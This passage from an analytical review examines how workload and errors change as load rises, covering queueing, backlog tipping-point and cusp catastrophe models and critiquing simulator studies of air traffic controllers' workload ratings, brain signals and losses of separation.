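If an item counts as a failure after half an hour, the model gives failure rates of about 2% at 12 items an hour, 14% at 16, 37% at 18 and 61% at 19. Performance declines steeply but without a sudden drop, and a careful observer could see it coming. The model's averages apply only after items have arrived at the same rate for a long time. Someone who starts with an empty desk and gets half an hour of arrivals at 19 an hour will have a line much shorter than the long-run average of 19 items, so the model exaggerates the danger of a short peak.

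Now suppose that at 18 items an hour the person cuts the handling time from three minutes to two. The person is then busy 60% of the time instead of 90%, and the time to completion drops from 30 minutes to five, which is less than the seven and a half minutes at 12 items an hour with three minutes spent on each. A supervisor who watched only completion times would conclude that the person had plenty of capacity left, although each item now gets a third less attention.

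People are more likely to cut handling time only as far as they need to. In the next table, the person cuts it just enough to keep the time to completion at seven and a half minutes, but can't handle an item in less than 1.875 minutes.

| Items per hour | Handling time per item | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 16 | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 24 | 1.875 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
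| 28 | 1.875 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 1.875 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 31 | 1.875 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 32 | 1.875 minutes | Grows without limit |

Performance now stays level while arrivals double, then worsens eightfold as they rise by another 29%. Without the trimming, arrivals had to rise by 58% to worsen performance that much. Adaptation has delayed the decline and made it steeper. The result looks much like the right half of the extended U, although the calculation includes no assumptions about stress.

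The calculation also assumes that hurried work is as good as careful work. At two minutes per item and 24 items an hour, the person is busy 80% of the time and the line is stable. But if haste causes one item in five to come back for another attempt, the person has 30 items an hour to handle. Those take the full hour, and the line grows without limit.

Controllers don't handle aircraft strictly in order, because keeping them separated comes first. A controller has minutes or less to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, and can't leave it until earlier tasks are done.

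### When a backlog slows the work

In the basic waiting-line model, a person works at the same speed whether two items are waiting or twenty. Rudolph and Repenning (2002) dropped that assumption in *Disaster Dynamics*. They built a mathematical model of people facing a stream of interruptions they know how to handle, and asked whether the number of interruptions alone could cause a disaster.

The model came from an analysis of the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which two Boeing 747s collided on a runway and 583 people died. A bomb attack had closed the airport where the aircraft were due to land. The KLM crew were nearing their limit on duty hours, the runways were narrow for such large aircraft, cloud was drifting across the airfield, and the tower's transmissions were garbled. None of these problems was especially new to an airline crew, but on this account they accumulated until the crew's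 grasp of the situation narrowed, and the captain began to take off without clearance.

Rudolph and Repenning measured an interruption by the number of mental steps needed to handle it. For an experienced controller, a new aircraft on approach takes a few steps, and an aircraft with serious mechanical trouble takes many. Unresolved steps accumulate in a backlog, and a step handled wrongly stays there until the person gets it right. In their example, the person normally resolves 10 steps a minute and wants to clear the backlog within one minute. Stress is the rate needed to clear the backlog in that time divided by the normal rate, so a backlog of 20 steps gives a stress of 2.

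The speed of work then follows an inverted U as stress rises. At first, people resolve interruptions faster, which shrinks the backlog and lowers stress. Past the peak, more stress slows them down, so the backlog grows and stress rises further.

The tipping point between these two regimes is the backlog at which the slowing person resolves interruptions exactly as fast as they arrive. The person recovers from a slightly smaller backlog, but a slightly larger one grows until performance collapses, even if nothing further goes wrong. The closer the normal arrival rate is to the maximum rate at which the person can resolve interruptions, the less extra backlog it takes to reach the tipping point.

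In one simulation, the arrival rate doubled for one minute and then returned to normal, and the system recovered. When the rate rose by 120% for one minute, the system coped for several minutes and then collapsed. The temporary overload had caused a permanent failure. This never happens in the basic waiting line, where the backlog always drains once arrivals fall below capacity.

Irregular arrivals can have the same effect. Rudolph and Repenning ran the model twice with an average of ten interruptions a minute. The system survived when the standard deviation was one, but when it was two, the system ran normally for more than fifty minutes and then collapsed within a few minutes. They then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variability. At the lowest level, survival times ranged from 78 minutes to 15,000 minutes (more than ten days). If real work behaves like this, a long clean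 record is little evidence of how near a person is to the tipping point.

#### Does the tipping point need an inverted U?

A weakness of this explanation is that it relies on the inverted U, and the evidence for that curve as a general law of stress is poor. Rudolph and Repenning replied to this criticism that studies that fail to find the curve often concern stress lasting weeks or months, while studies of people working under severe time pressure tend to find it.

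An extended U also produces a tipping point, so the tipping point doesn't depend on that reply. Suppose ten interruptions arrive each minute. A person can resolve 12 a minute at any backlog from 12 to 40, and above 40 the rate falls by 0.6 a minute for each additional item. If a surge brings the backlog to 30, it shrinks by two a minute and is back to normal in about ten minutes. At a backlog of 43, the person resolves 10.2 a minute and recovers, very slowly at first. At 44, the person resolves 9.6 a minute, fewer than arrive, so the backlog keeps growing.

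The extended U changes the warning signs of collapse. Rudolph and Repenning suggested that a rising backlog, together with output that improves and then declines, could be an early signal. With the extended U, output instead stays at 12 a minute while the backlog climbs from 12 to 40. Someone monitoring only completed work would see nothing wrong over most of that range, so they would also need to track the backlog.

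Rudolph and Repenning concluded that a tipping point exists whenever unresolved interruptions accumulate and the accumulation eventually reduces performance. That is slightly too strong, because performance must also fall below the rate at which interruptions arrive. A stressed person who slowed from resolving 12 interruptions a minute to 11, and no further, would still keep up with 10 arriving each minute. There would also be no tipping point if performance levelled off without falling, as in the simulations with a fixed bottleneck. An experiment would therefore need to test whether an overloaded controller completes less correct work per minute than a busy one, or the same amount.

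The model also gives reason to doubt some common advice. Stepping back to rethink a problem takes time, during which the backlog grows, so close to the tipping point it can cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. Briefing a helper also takes time. Rudolph and Repenning recommend rules that people settle in advance and follow without debate, such as the fixed hour at which climbers on Everest must turn back. They also recommend removing work from the backlog. In one case they discuss, an aircraft carrier had five aircraft waiting to land, three of them with mechanical trouble, and sent one to an airfield ashore. That aircraft ran out of fuel and its crew ejected safely, but the other four landed without incident.

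None of this shows that people have such tipping points. Tenerife helped to shape the model, so it can't also serve as a test. *Learning from Accident and Error* (Morrison and Rudolph, 2011) applies the same model to hospital emergency departments, where earlier studies had found that doctors are interrupted about ten times an hour. Its argument rests on the simulation, so it extends the theory to a new setting without testing it.

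### The cusp model

The psychologist Stephen Guastello models workload with an equation that includes a sudden jump. The model comes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that classifies how a smooth change in causes can produce an abrupt change in results. Hancock and Warm had mentioned one of the theory's shapes, the cusp, as a possible form for the edge of their extended U.

The equation is

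y³ − by − a = 0.

Here a can stand for load and y for how far performance has degraded. The zero on each scale is arbitrary, so a negative y means less degradation than the midpoint. The quantity b determines whether performance changes smoothly or jumps.

When b is 3, degradation (y) rises slowly from −2 to −1 as load (a) rises from −2 to 2. At a = 2 the low-degradation solution disappears, and y jumps from −1 to 2. Reducing the load slightly doesn't reverse the jump. Degradation stays high until a has fallen to −2, where y drops from 1 to −2. Because of this hysteresis, y may be about −1.7 or 1.7 at a load of zero, depending on whether the person has already failed.

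When b is zero or negative, each load has only one possible level of degradation, so degradation never jumps. For positive b, the jumps come at a = ±2(b/3)^1.5, so they move closer together as b shrinks. At b = 1, they come at about a = ±0.38.

*Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue in a Verbally Cued* (Guastello, Boeh and colleagues, 2012) explains b by comparing a person to a beam under a weight. A stiff beam holds its shape until the weight is too great and then snaps, whereas an elastic one bends. Similarly, a person with rigid habits would have a high b and fail abruptly, while a flexible person would have a low b and get worse gradually. In the waiting-line example, however, the person who adapted had the steeper decline. Both could be right if "flexible" has two meanings: having more adaptations to use, and being able to give up performance a little at a time.

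#### How well does it fit?

To test the model, Guastello and colleagues had 129 undergraduates match picture cards to riddles. In one session the students worked alone with the cards face up. In another, most of them competed in pairs with the cards face down, which relied more on memory. The researchers offered some students extra course credit for winning and limited some to 90 seconds a turn. They used the cusp equation to predict how each student's score would change between sessions, with anxiety as b and the offer of credit as a.

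The cusp model accounted for 53% of the variance in the change in scores. A linear model of the same change accounted for only 5%, and a linear model that predicted the second score from the first accounted for 13%.

The comparison favors the cusp model because that model included each student's starting score, once cubed and once multiplied by anxiety, while the linear model of change left it out. The starting score predicts change almost automatically. Suppose a group's scores on two days are unrelated but equally spread. Anyone who did unusually well on the first day will probably do worse on the second, so the first score alone will account for half the variance in the change, even though it doesn't help predict the second score.

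The linear model that accounted for 13% of the variance did include the starting score, but it predicted the second score, not the change. Since the change is the second score minus the first, the same model also predicts the change, with the same errors. If scores were equally spread in both sessions, it would account for roughly half the variance in the change, because the first score was only weakly related to the second. That is close to the cusp model's 53%, so most of the cusp model's apparent advantage may come from predicting the change instead of the second score.

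The same study tested a cusp model of fatigue on five measures. The linear model with a starting score did better on arithmetic, spelling and the card task, and the cusp model did better on the two measures of memory. These comparisons have the same flaw, which can favour either model. It favours the linear model when the first score strongly predicts the second, as in arithmetic.

Guastello's later studies usually report that the cusp model fits better than linear alternatives. Guastello (2020), in *Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue*, an account of the whole project, includes a memory experiment with 113 students in which the workload model accounted for 98% of the variance. That would be an extraordinary fit for any theory of human performance, and it may be partly because the starting score appears on both sides of the equation. Guastello, Correro and Marra, in *Cusp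 catastrophe models for cognitive workload and fatigue in teams*, also found that the cusp model fit better for 44 teams of students in a simulated emergency.

The variables used for b also change from study to study. Anxiety worked in the card experiment but not in an earlier memory experiment. Later studies used frustration, conscientiousness, self-control or a preference for flexible ways of doing algebra. Guastello and colleagues reasonably suggest that different tasks call for different kinds of resilience. But if researchers can choose b after seeing which variable fits, the model is hard to refute.

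A model can fit two scores per person well even if nobody's performance changed suddenly. To detect a sudden change, researchers would have to raise one person's load in small steps, lower it again, and compare performance at the same load on the way up and on the way down.

### What would tell the mechanisms apart?

Each mechanism makes a different prediction about what happens when load rises and then returns to its earlier level.

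| Mechanism | As load rises | After load returns to its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | Level, then a gentle decline, with a drop for tasks that need a minimum | Recovers at once |
| Compensatory control | Main task level while costs grow elsewhere | Main task recovers, but low-effort habits may linger |
| Waiting line | Delays grow steeply but smoothly | Recovers once the backlog has drained |
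| Backlog that slows the work | Level, then collapse past a tipping point | Stays down if the backlog is past the tipping point |
| Cusp with high b | Level, then a jump | Stays down until load falls well below the point of the jump |

A slow recovery isn't enough to prove hysteresis, because an ordinary waiting line also takes time to clear. If someone who can handle 20 items an hour receives 24 in an hour, about four will be left waiting. If arrivals then drop to 12 an hour, that backlog takes about half an hour to clear. Researchers would have to calculate this delay first, then check whether performance stays down for longer.

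A collapse caused by backlog would be harder to tell from a cusp-type jump, since performance stays low in both. Experimenters could pause a simulator after a controller has begun to fail, remove the unanswered requests, and restart it with the same traffic. The controller should recover if the backlog caused the failure. If the controller is instead in the cusp model's degraded state, removing the requests should help only if it lowers the load far enough. The pause would have to be short, or the controller might recover simply by resting.

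### Using up the reserve

Several of these mechanisms could produce the same outward pattern, called decompensation. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, defines it as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt while disturbances mount. At first the system compensates for a growing disturbance, and its results barely change. When it can't compensate any further, its results deteriorate quickly, even if the disturbance is growing no faster than before.

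An autopilot can fail this way when ice builds up on one wing. It keeps the aircraft level by moving the controls further and further to counter the imbalance, and the crew may notice nothing. When it can't correct any further, it disconnects, and the pilots suddenly have to control an aircraft that is rolling towards the iced wing. Because the wings stay level until then, the pilots would get an earlier warning from an instrument that shows how far the autopilot has moved the controls than from one that shows the angle of the wings.

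In the waiting-line example, the equivalent instrument would show handling time. The person began with three minutes per item and could not go below 1.875, which left a reserve of 1.125 minutes. At 16 items an hour the person had used 44% of that reserve, and at 24 they had used all of it, but the time to completion stayed at seven and a half minutes. A supervisor would also need to know how fast the reserve was shrinking.

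## Does controllers' workload jump at a threshold as traffic rises?

Air traffic control has no direct measure of a controller's spare capacity, so researchers usually use workload ratings. If spare capacity runs out abruptly, the ratings might stay low over a wide range of traffic and then rise sharply. Ratings followed this pattern in one American simulator study from the mid-2000s, but rose in a straight line in another from the same period.

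### Adding aircraft until controllers lost the picture

*A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density* (Lee, Mercer and colleagues, 2005) describes an informal test at a NASA research centre to find the most traffic a controller could handle. Two certified controllers took part, each paired with a retired controller or supervisor who looked after the surrounding airspace. The two controllers worked the same traffic at the same time in separate copies of three high-altitude sectors. They had advanced tools and could send route and speed changes to aircraft as text, so the traffic limits they reached don't carry over to a sector that relies on voice.

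After two days of training, the four participants agreed on what would count as unmanageable. Traffic became unmanageable when the controller lost the picture, even if no two aircraft had come too close. (They also listed signs that this point was near.)

Lee and colleagues then used a staircase procedure borrowed from perception experiments. Each run lasted 30 to 40 minutes, with traffic building for 15 minutes and then holding steady. After each run, the participants decided together whether the controllers could have handled more aircraft. If so, the next run's peak had four more. If the traffic had been unmanageable, it had two fewer. For example, if the controllers coped with a peak of 18 aircraft in a sector, they would try 22 next. If 22 was too many, they would try 20, and if they coped with that, 20 was the sector's maximum.

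The table shows the average number of aircraft during the busiest ten minutes.

| Sector | Moderate workload | Maximum workload | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardmore | 17.2 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Wichita Falls | 15.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| Amarillo | Not recorded | 21 | 23 |

The Ardmore figures don't establish a threshold, although 5.5 more aircraft, an increase of 32%, took the controllers from a moderate workload to losing the picture. A proportional 32% rise in workload hardly seems enough to explain that change. But the three levels are almost equally far apart, so a straight line could also fit them if workload starts rising only well above zero aircraft. The procedure also kept the levels close together, because it began with traffic the controllers had handled in training and never added more than four aircraft at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that these runs did not directly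 demonstrate a non-linear relationship.

The Wichita Falls result is odder, because the controllers had slightly fewer aircraft at maximum workload than at moderate workload. Because of a fault, the simulator logged the count there only every five minutes, so a ten-minute average rests on very few readings. The controllers also accepted four more aircraft from neighbouring sectors in the maximum-workload run and issued between 3 and 11 more clearances (instructions to change route, speed or altitude). Their task load rose even though the aircraft count did not, but Lee and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancy.

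Clearances at Ardmore followed a different pattern. Between the moderate and maximum runs, one controller went from 22 clearances to 32 and the other from 32 to 40. Between the maximum and unmanageable runs, neither number changed much. The controllers may already have been issuing clearances as fast as they could, so the extra traffic waited. However, the other two sectors mostly showed small increases between levels, so this explanation is a guess based on two controllers in one sector.

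The main evidence for a threshold came from a separate study in June 2004, in which controllers working the Amarillo sector rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. Lee and colleagues plotted the ratings from four runs against the peak number of aircraft in each interval. Ratings stayed low up to 16 aircraft and climbed steeply from 16 to 22. An S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line or an exponential curve. Extending the trend from traffic of up to 16 aircraft would have badly underestimated workload at 22.

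### The straight line

A year later, Hah, Willems and Phillips (2006), in *The Effect of Air Traffic Increase on Controller Workload*, reported an experiment at the FAA's research centre near Atlantic City. Sixteen controllers worked in teams of two, with one person on the radar and the other assisting. Computer problems spoiled the data from two teams, which left six. Each team worked three scenarios, built around 21, 27 and 35 aircraft, and the actual number in the sector ranged from 14 to 38. The radar controllers' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, followed the line

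rating = 0.306 × aircraft − 3.373.

The fitted line gives a workload rating of 3.1 at 21 aircraft, 5.2 at 28 and 7.3 at 35, so each additional aircraft adds the same amount to the predicted rating. The line accounted for 52% of the variance in the ratings (R² = 0.52). Allowing it to bend raised that only to 53%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Hah and colleagues objected to the S-shaped curve because Lee's full analysis, published in a companion paper, covered only three controllers, and because Lee had not tested whether the curve's advantage over a straight line was statistically significant. An S-curve can be nearly straight or bend, so it will usually fit a little better than a line even when the true relationship is straight. Across Lee's three controllers, a line accounted for 27%, 54% and 77% of the variance. The average of 53% is almost the same as in the Atlantic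 City experiment, but the spread suggests that a line described one controller well and another poorly.

Both objections are fair, but six teams is also a small sample, and Hah and colleagues may not have tested Lee's curve. They compared eleven shapes, including one called S, and their list matches a standard menu in the statistics program SPSS. The S-curve on that menu has two adjustable numbers and must start from zero. *Power law model for subjective mental workload* (Fürstenau and Radüntz, 2021) describes Lee's curve as having four, so it can stay flat at a low rating, climb, and level off again. If Hah and colleagues used the SPSS version, they rejected a less flexible curve than Lee's.

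Their data also contain weak evidence that workload ratings may be nearly level at lower traffic. Among the ratings at 26 aircraft or fewer, the straight line accounted for only 3% of the variance. Some drop is expected, because a line with the same slope explains less of the variance over a narrower range. But if the aircraft counts had a standard deviation of 5.5 overall and 2.5 in the lower range, which is plausible for this spread, a line with the same slope and scatter throughout would still account for about 18% in the lower range. Under these assumptions, an R² of 3% corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.11 per aircraft, about a third of the overall figure. The evidence is weak because the spreads are assumed and the test for a bend over the full range found nothing.

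The two studies could both be right if the controllers' limits lay at different traffic levels. At 22.7 aircraft, which was unmanageable at Ardmore, the Atlantic City line gives a workload rating of 3.6 out of 10. The Atlantic City controllers worked in pairs and had to keep aircraft three miles apart instead of five, so they could presumably handle more traffic. Any steep climb in their workload would come at a higher count, perhaps above 30 aircraft.

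### Curves fitted to ratings and brain signals

Fürstenau and Radüntz tested 21 people in a German simulator of an airport's approach sector. Thirteen were approach controllers, three were tower controllers and five were research-centre employees with enough expertise for the task. They handled 25, 35, 45 and 55 aircraft an hour. The sector's capacity was 45, and 55 was more than it would ever receive. Every five minutes they rated their workload from 1 (under-utilised) to 5 (excessive).

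The researchers described the average ratings with a logistic curve, a type of S-curve often used for populations growing on a limited supply of food. Here the limited supply is the controller's mental resources. With n as the number of aircraft an hour, their fitted curve is

rating = 5 / (1 + 4e^(−n/26.3)).

The curve starts at 1 with no traffic, is steepest at about 36 aircraft an hour, and levels off towards 5. Even at its steepest, ten more aircraft an hour add about half a point. The table compares the curve with a straight line fitted to the same four averages.

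| Aircraft an hour | Average rating | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.92 | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| 35 | 2.45 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| 45 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| 55 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.37 |

The data don't distinguish an S-shaped (logistic) curve from a straight line, and Fürstenau and Radüntz themselves call the relationship nearly linear over the traffic they tested. The S shape comes mostly from their assumptions about the ends of the scale. Ratings can't go below 1 or above 5, so they have to level off somewhere, whatever happens to the controller. In the experiment, the average rating never got close to 5. A logistic curve is therefore evidence of a threshold only if its middle section is steep, and this one has a gentle slope.

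Half of the runs included a pilot who asked for priority because of a sick passenger. The request made no difference to the average rating at 25 and 35 aircraft an hour, but raised it by 0.16 points at 45 and 0.22 points at 55. Fürstenau and Radüntz estimated that the effect began at about 31 aircraft an hour. This would make sense if controllers can absorb an extra problem only while they have spare capacity. However, the differences are small, and the gap between ratings with and without the request widens gradually, without a jump.

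In the same experiment, Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues (2020) also measured workload from brain activity, which did not depend on anyone's opinion. *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* reports that they recorded participants' brain signals through 25 scalp electrodes. Software classified the signals twice a second as low, moderate or high workload, and the researchers converted these classifications into an index from 0 to 100. The index rose with traffic, but among the 12 people whose ratings had varied most, it did not differ significantly between 45 and 55 aircraft an hour.

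If workload had a threshold near the top of this range, the index should have climbed faster there, but it levelled off. Radüntz and colleagues suggest that the controllers may have changed their strategy at the highest traffic level. The number of radio calls levelled off in a similar way, after rising on the fitted curve from about 215 an hour at the lightest traffic to about 345 at the heaviest. This happened because a call, the pilot's reply and a short pause take about nine seconds in total, so an hour has room for only about 400 calls. A measure can therefore level off at its own limit while the demands on the controller are still growing.

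Most newer experiments were not designed to find a threshold. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (2025) reports at least two distinct workload regimes in simulated en-route control, low and high. But the experiment used a few fixed levels of traffic and airspace complexity, and two widely separated levels of demand would produce two levels of workload even if workload rose smoothly between them. Shao, Li and Sun (2024), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, trained software to sort controllers' brain signals into four categories. *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* describes tests of 41 licensed controllers at preset traffic densities. Such studies can show that a sensor distinguishes easy traffic from hard traffic, but not how workload changes in between.

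### How averaging can hide a cliff

Averaging across controllers can smooth out jumps in workload ratings, just as it can smooth out abrupt failures. Suppose each controller's performance collapses at an exact number of aircraft, and that this number varies between controllers along a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose each controller also rates their workload 2 before the collapse and 9 after it.

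| Aircraft | Share of controllers who have collapsed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2% | 2.2 |
| 17 | 16% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 23 | 84% | 7.9 |
| 26 | 98% | 8.8 |

The average rating in this group rises in almost a straight line from 17 to 23 aircraft, even though nobody ever gives a rating between 2 and 9. Within that range, one more aircraft would leave most controllers unaffected and make a few jump from a low rating to a high one. A planner who saw only the averages would expect it to make everyone slightly busier.

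Controllers' actual limits vary. In *Future En Route Workstation Study (FEWS II)*, Willems and Hah (2008) told six teams of controllers to stop a simulation when they could no longer control the traffic safely and efficiently. One team stopped a run after 14 minutes, with a peak of 23 aircraft. The next shortest run lasted 24 minutes, and controllers still working at 22 minutes had as many as 28 aircraft. Some of these differences may reflect how willing controllers were to stop, since they could do so before actually failing.

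Averaging could have produced the straight line at Atlantic City only if the limits varied enough. For a group like the one in the table, the average's steepest slope is about 0.4 times the size of the jump, divided by the standard deviation of the limits. Jumps of seven points would produce the observed slope of 0.306 if the standard deviation were about nine aircraft, which seems too large for experienced controllers in one sector. Jumps of four points would require a standard deviation of about five, which is more believable. So averaging could hide moderate jumps in that experiment, but probably not jumps from one end of the scale to the other.

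Fürstenau and Radüntz published each participant's average rating for every run. Three participants' ratings seem to jump, each at a different traffic level.

| Participant | Type of run | 25 an hour | 35 an hour | 45 an hour | 55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Ordinary | 1.50 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 17 | Ordinary | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 24 | Ordinary | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
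| Average of the three | Ordinary | 1.83 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 3.50 |
| 14 | With priority request | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 3.60 |
| 17 | With priority request | 1.80 | 2.60 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 24 | With priority request | 1.60 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.40 |

In the ordinary runs, the three sets of ratings look like steps, although their average rises gradually. These steps are weak evidence that each person had a threshold, because they did not reappear in the same places when the participants worked the same four traffic levels with a priority request. In those runs, the ratings of participants 14 and 17 rose fairly evenly, and participant 24's biggest rise came between 25 and 35 aircraft an hour instead of between 45 and 55. The original steps may be due to chance, since each figure in the ordinary runs is an average of only four ratings and a few people in a group of 21 will appear to jump somewhere.

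Following individual controllers is therefore not enough. If one controller's limit is 17 aircraft on a tired afternoon and 23 on a good morning, averaging that person's runs will smooth out the jump just as averaging across people does. Lining up the runs at the point where each rating rose most would avoid the smoothing, but it would produce an apparent step even from random numbers. A sounder method would be to estimate each controller's threshold from half of the runs and check whether workload jumps there in the other half.

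### How a scale can turn a slope into a step

Ratings can also make a steady rise in workload look like a jump. If a controller's workload rises by the same amount with every aircraft, but the controller thinks of it only as "fine" or "too much" and presses 2 for one and 6 for the other, the ratings will jump when workload crosses the line between the two.

Lee and colleagues took their S-curve as a sign that controllers perceive workload in categories, but it could equally mean that controllers report it in categories. This problem is worse for the staircase test, which sorted traffic into only three levels and used "unmanageable" to mean losing the picture, not just being very busy.

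The wording of a rating scale can create steps that aren't in the workload itself. On the Atlantic City scale, a rating of 5 still meant a low chance of error, a 6 meant some chance, and a 9 meant that the controller would probably have to leave tasks unfinished. On the German scale, a controller at 3 could keep working continuously, one at 4 could not work at that level for very long, and one at 5 was losing track of the full picture. Fürstenau and Radüntz acknowledge that the levels may not be evenly spaced, so moving from 3 to 4 may not take the same extra load as moving from 4 to 5. If the spacing is uneven, ratings that rise in a straight line may correspond to workload that rises in a curve, and vice versa.

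Uneven spacing can't explain every pattern, though. If researchers add aircraft one at a time and controllers' ratings skip from 2 to 6 in run after run, then either workload has jumped or the controllers are ignoring most of the scale. Researchers could help settle this by asking the same people to rate an unrelated task that gets harder in small steps. If they use the whole scale there, the jump in workload is more likely to be real. By this standard, the evidence from Amarillo is suggestive at best, because ratings rose from low to high over a range of six aircraft.

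### What ratings can show about performance

On the extended-U model, a jump in workload would be a warning of a drop in performance, but even a perfectly measured jump would not be the drop itself. Workload ratings can also stay low while the work is going badly. At Atlantic City, the radar controllers in three of the six teams had difficulty controlling the traffic with more than 30 aircraft in the sector, yet did not rate their workload high. Hah and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

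These controllers may have been reluctant to admit that they were struggling, just as some US controllers are reluctant to ask for help. They may also have dropped so many tasks that the rest felt manageable, or not realised how badly things were going. Participants in Lee and colleagues' test said that a controller near the maximum can feel fine even when one more simple request would be too much. Low ratings from struggling controllers would lower the average at the top end, which could make a steepening curve look straight.

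They also cast doubt on Hah and colleagues' practical conclusion. Hah and colleagues predicted that a team with these tools could handle up to about 28 aircraft, a third more than the usual 21 in a busy sector, because a rating of 5 stood for a low chance of error and the line reaches 5 at about 27 aircraft. That prediction assumes that controllers can judge their own chance of error, which is doubtful if half of them gave ratings that didn't reflect their difficulties. Researchers would have to count the errors separately.

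Steady workload ratings can be accurate. In the German experiment, nine of the 21 participants reported little change in workload as traffic rose, and their brain signals did not change significantly either. At the heaviest traffic level, they also shortened the route of the aircraft with the sick passenger more consistently than the other group did. Losses of separation were too rare in both groups to compare statistically. These nine people may have found the extra traffic easy to handle.

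A supervisor could not have distinguished these nine from the three at Atlantic City by the ratings alone. A high rating is a good reason to send help, but a controller with a low rating in a busy sector may still be unable to take another aircraft.

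## Do errors rise as sharply as workload?

Struggling controllers sometimes give low workload ratings, so researchers also need to count errors. Losses of separation are so rare in ordinary traffic that, to produce enough of them to compare, an experiment needs far more aircraft than a real sector would accept.

### Three times the normal traffic

Homola (2008) ran such an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, reported in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*. Nine participants each managed two combined en-route sectors in half-hour runs. The lightest runs had about 30 aircraft present at any moment, which is normal for that airspace, and the others had about 60 or 90.

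The participants did only one part of a controller's job, resolving conflicts between aircraft that would otherwise come too close. Software found every conflict and listed it up to 12 minutes ahead. Participants changed the route or altitude of one of the aircraft, using a tool that let them try out a change before sending it as text. In the manual runs, they worked out each solution themselves. In other runs, they could ask an algorithm for a suggestion and accept, change or reject it. Homola also let the algorithm handle the same traffic alone.

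| Aircraft present | Conflicts built into the traffic | Losses of separation, manual | Losses of separation, with suggestions | Losses of separation, algorithm alone | Average workload, manual (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 60 | About 32 | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.57 |
| 90 | 61 or 73 | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 | 5.12 |

In the manual runs, errors rose far more sharply than workload. Between 60 and 90 aircraft, the average workload rating rose from 2.6 to 5.1, while losses of separation increased nearly sixteenfold, to almost one a minute. The comparison is slightly unfair because ratings, unlike error counts, can't go above 7. But the ratings were also a poor warning at 60 aircraft, when they were well below 7. Participants lost separation almost twice per half-hour, which no control room would tolerate, yet even their highest rating in each run averaged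 only 3.7.

Errors rise partly because more traffic creates more conflicts. Each aircraft can conflict with every other, so the number of conflicts grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft, and Homola designed the scenarios to reflect this. Going from 60 to 90 aircraft therefore doubled the task load, measured in conflicts. If every loss of separation was one of the conflicts built into the traffic, the share that participants failed to prevent still rose steeply, from about 1% at 30 aircraft to 6% at 60 and 42% at 90.

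It doesn't require a collapse, however. On the same assumption, participants resolved about 30 conflicts per run at 60 aircraft and 39 at 90. Someone who can resolve at most 39 conflicts in half an hour would produce these figures without getting any worse at the work. In Rudolph and Repenning's model of backlogs, a person past the tipping point completes less work than before, but these participants completed more. With only three levels of traffic, though, their output could have peaked at 75 aircraft and been falling by 90.

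The estimate is also rough, because solving one conflict can create another. When suggestions were available, participants attempted about 63 solutions per run at 60 aircraft, twice the number of conflicts Homola had built in. Some of these solutions were probably second attempts, and others may have addressed conflicts caused by earlier ones.

Working controllers might have done better than these participants. Only four of the nine had been controllers, all retired; four were pilots who had recently graduated from a university aviation programme, and one was a student about to apply for controller training. On the other hand, the average of 28 leaves out someone who found the traffic unmanageable. Participants gave up on four runs, all manual with 90 aircraft, and Homola excluded from the error counts one retired controller who gave up both times.

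The algorithm's suggestions prevented most of the errors at 90 aircraft. Participants asked for a suggestion in 73% of their solutions at 30 aircraft and 96% at 90. The share of suggestions they modified fell from 9% to 3%, even though they rated the suggestions less acceptable at 90 aircraft (5.7 out of 7, down from 6.6). They were apparently settling for solutions they liked less, much as US controllers said they take the first satisfactory plan when busy. This did little harm here because the algorithm was good enough that, working alone, it lost separation about as often as the participants did with its help.

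### Does performance recover when traffic falls?

Homola kept traffic roughly steady within each run, so the experiment can't show whether someone who failed at 90 aircraft would recover at 60. *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*, by Edwards, Gabets and colleagues, studied changing traffic, though at levels the controllers could handle. Eight former controllers from the Oakland en-route centre worked 90-minute simulator runs in which they had to deliver aircraft to the Phoenix approach sector on schedule. Traffic went from low to high to low in one run, and from high to low to high in the other. Each level lasted 20 minutes, with gradual changes between levels. The controllers rated their workload every three minutes on a five-point scale.

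| Run | Measure | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | Workload | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
| Low, high, low | Average delay (seconds) | 10.5 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| High, low, high | Workload | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| High, low, high | Average delay (seconds) | 13.9 | 7.7 | −1.7 |

In the first of these runs, the controllers rated the second quiet period as more work than the first, although the traffic was almost the same. This looks like hysteresis, with workload staying high after traffic falls. But the quiet period in the other run also followed 20 busy minutes, and the controllers rated it only 2.87. If a busy spell were enough to keep workload up, that rating should have been higher too.

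Tiredness is a simpler explanation. The rating of 3.33 came more than an hour into the run, when the controllers' average fatigue was 3.2, compared with 2.2 in the quiet period of the other run. Edwards and colleagues suggest instead that controllers used the quiet middle period to recover, whereas a quiet start left them under-stimulated and made the rest of the run feel harder.

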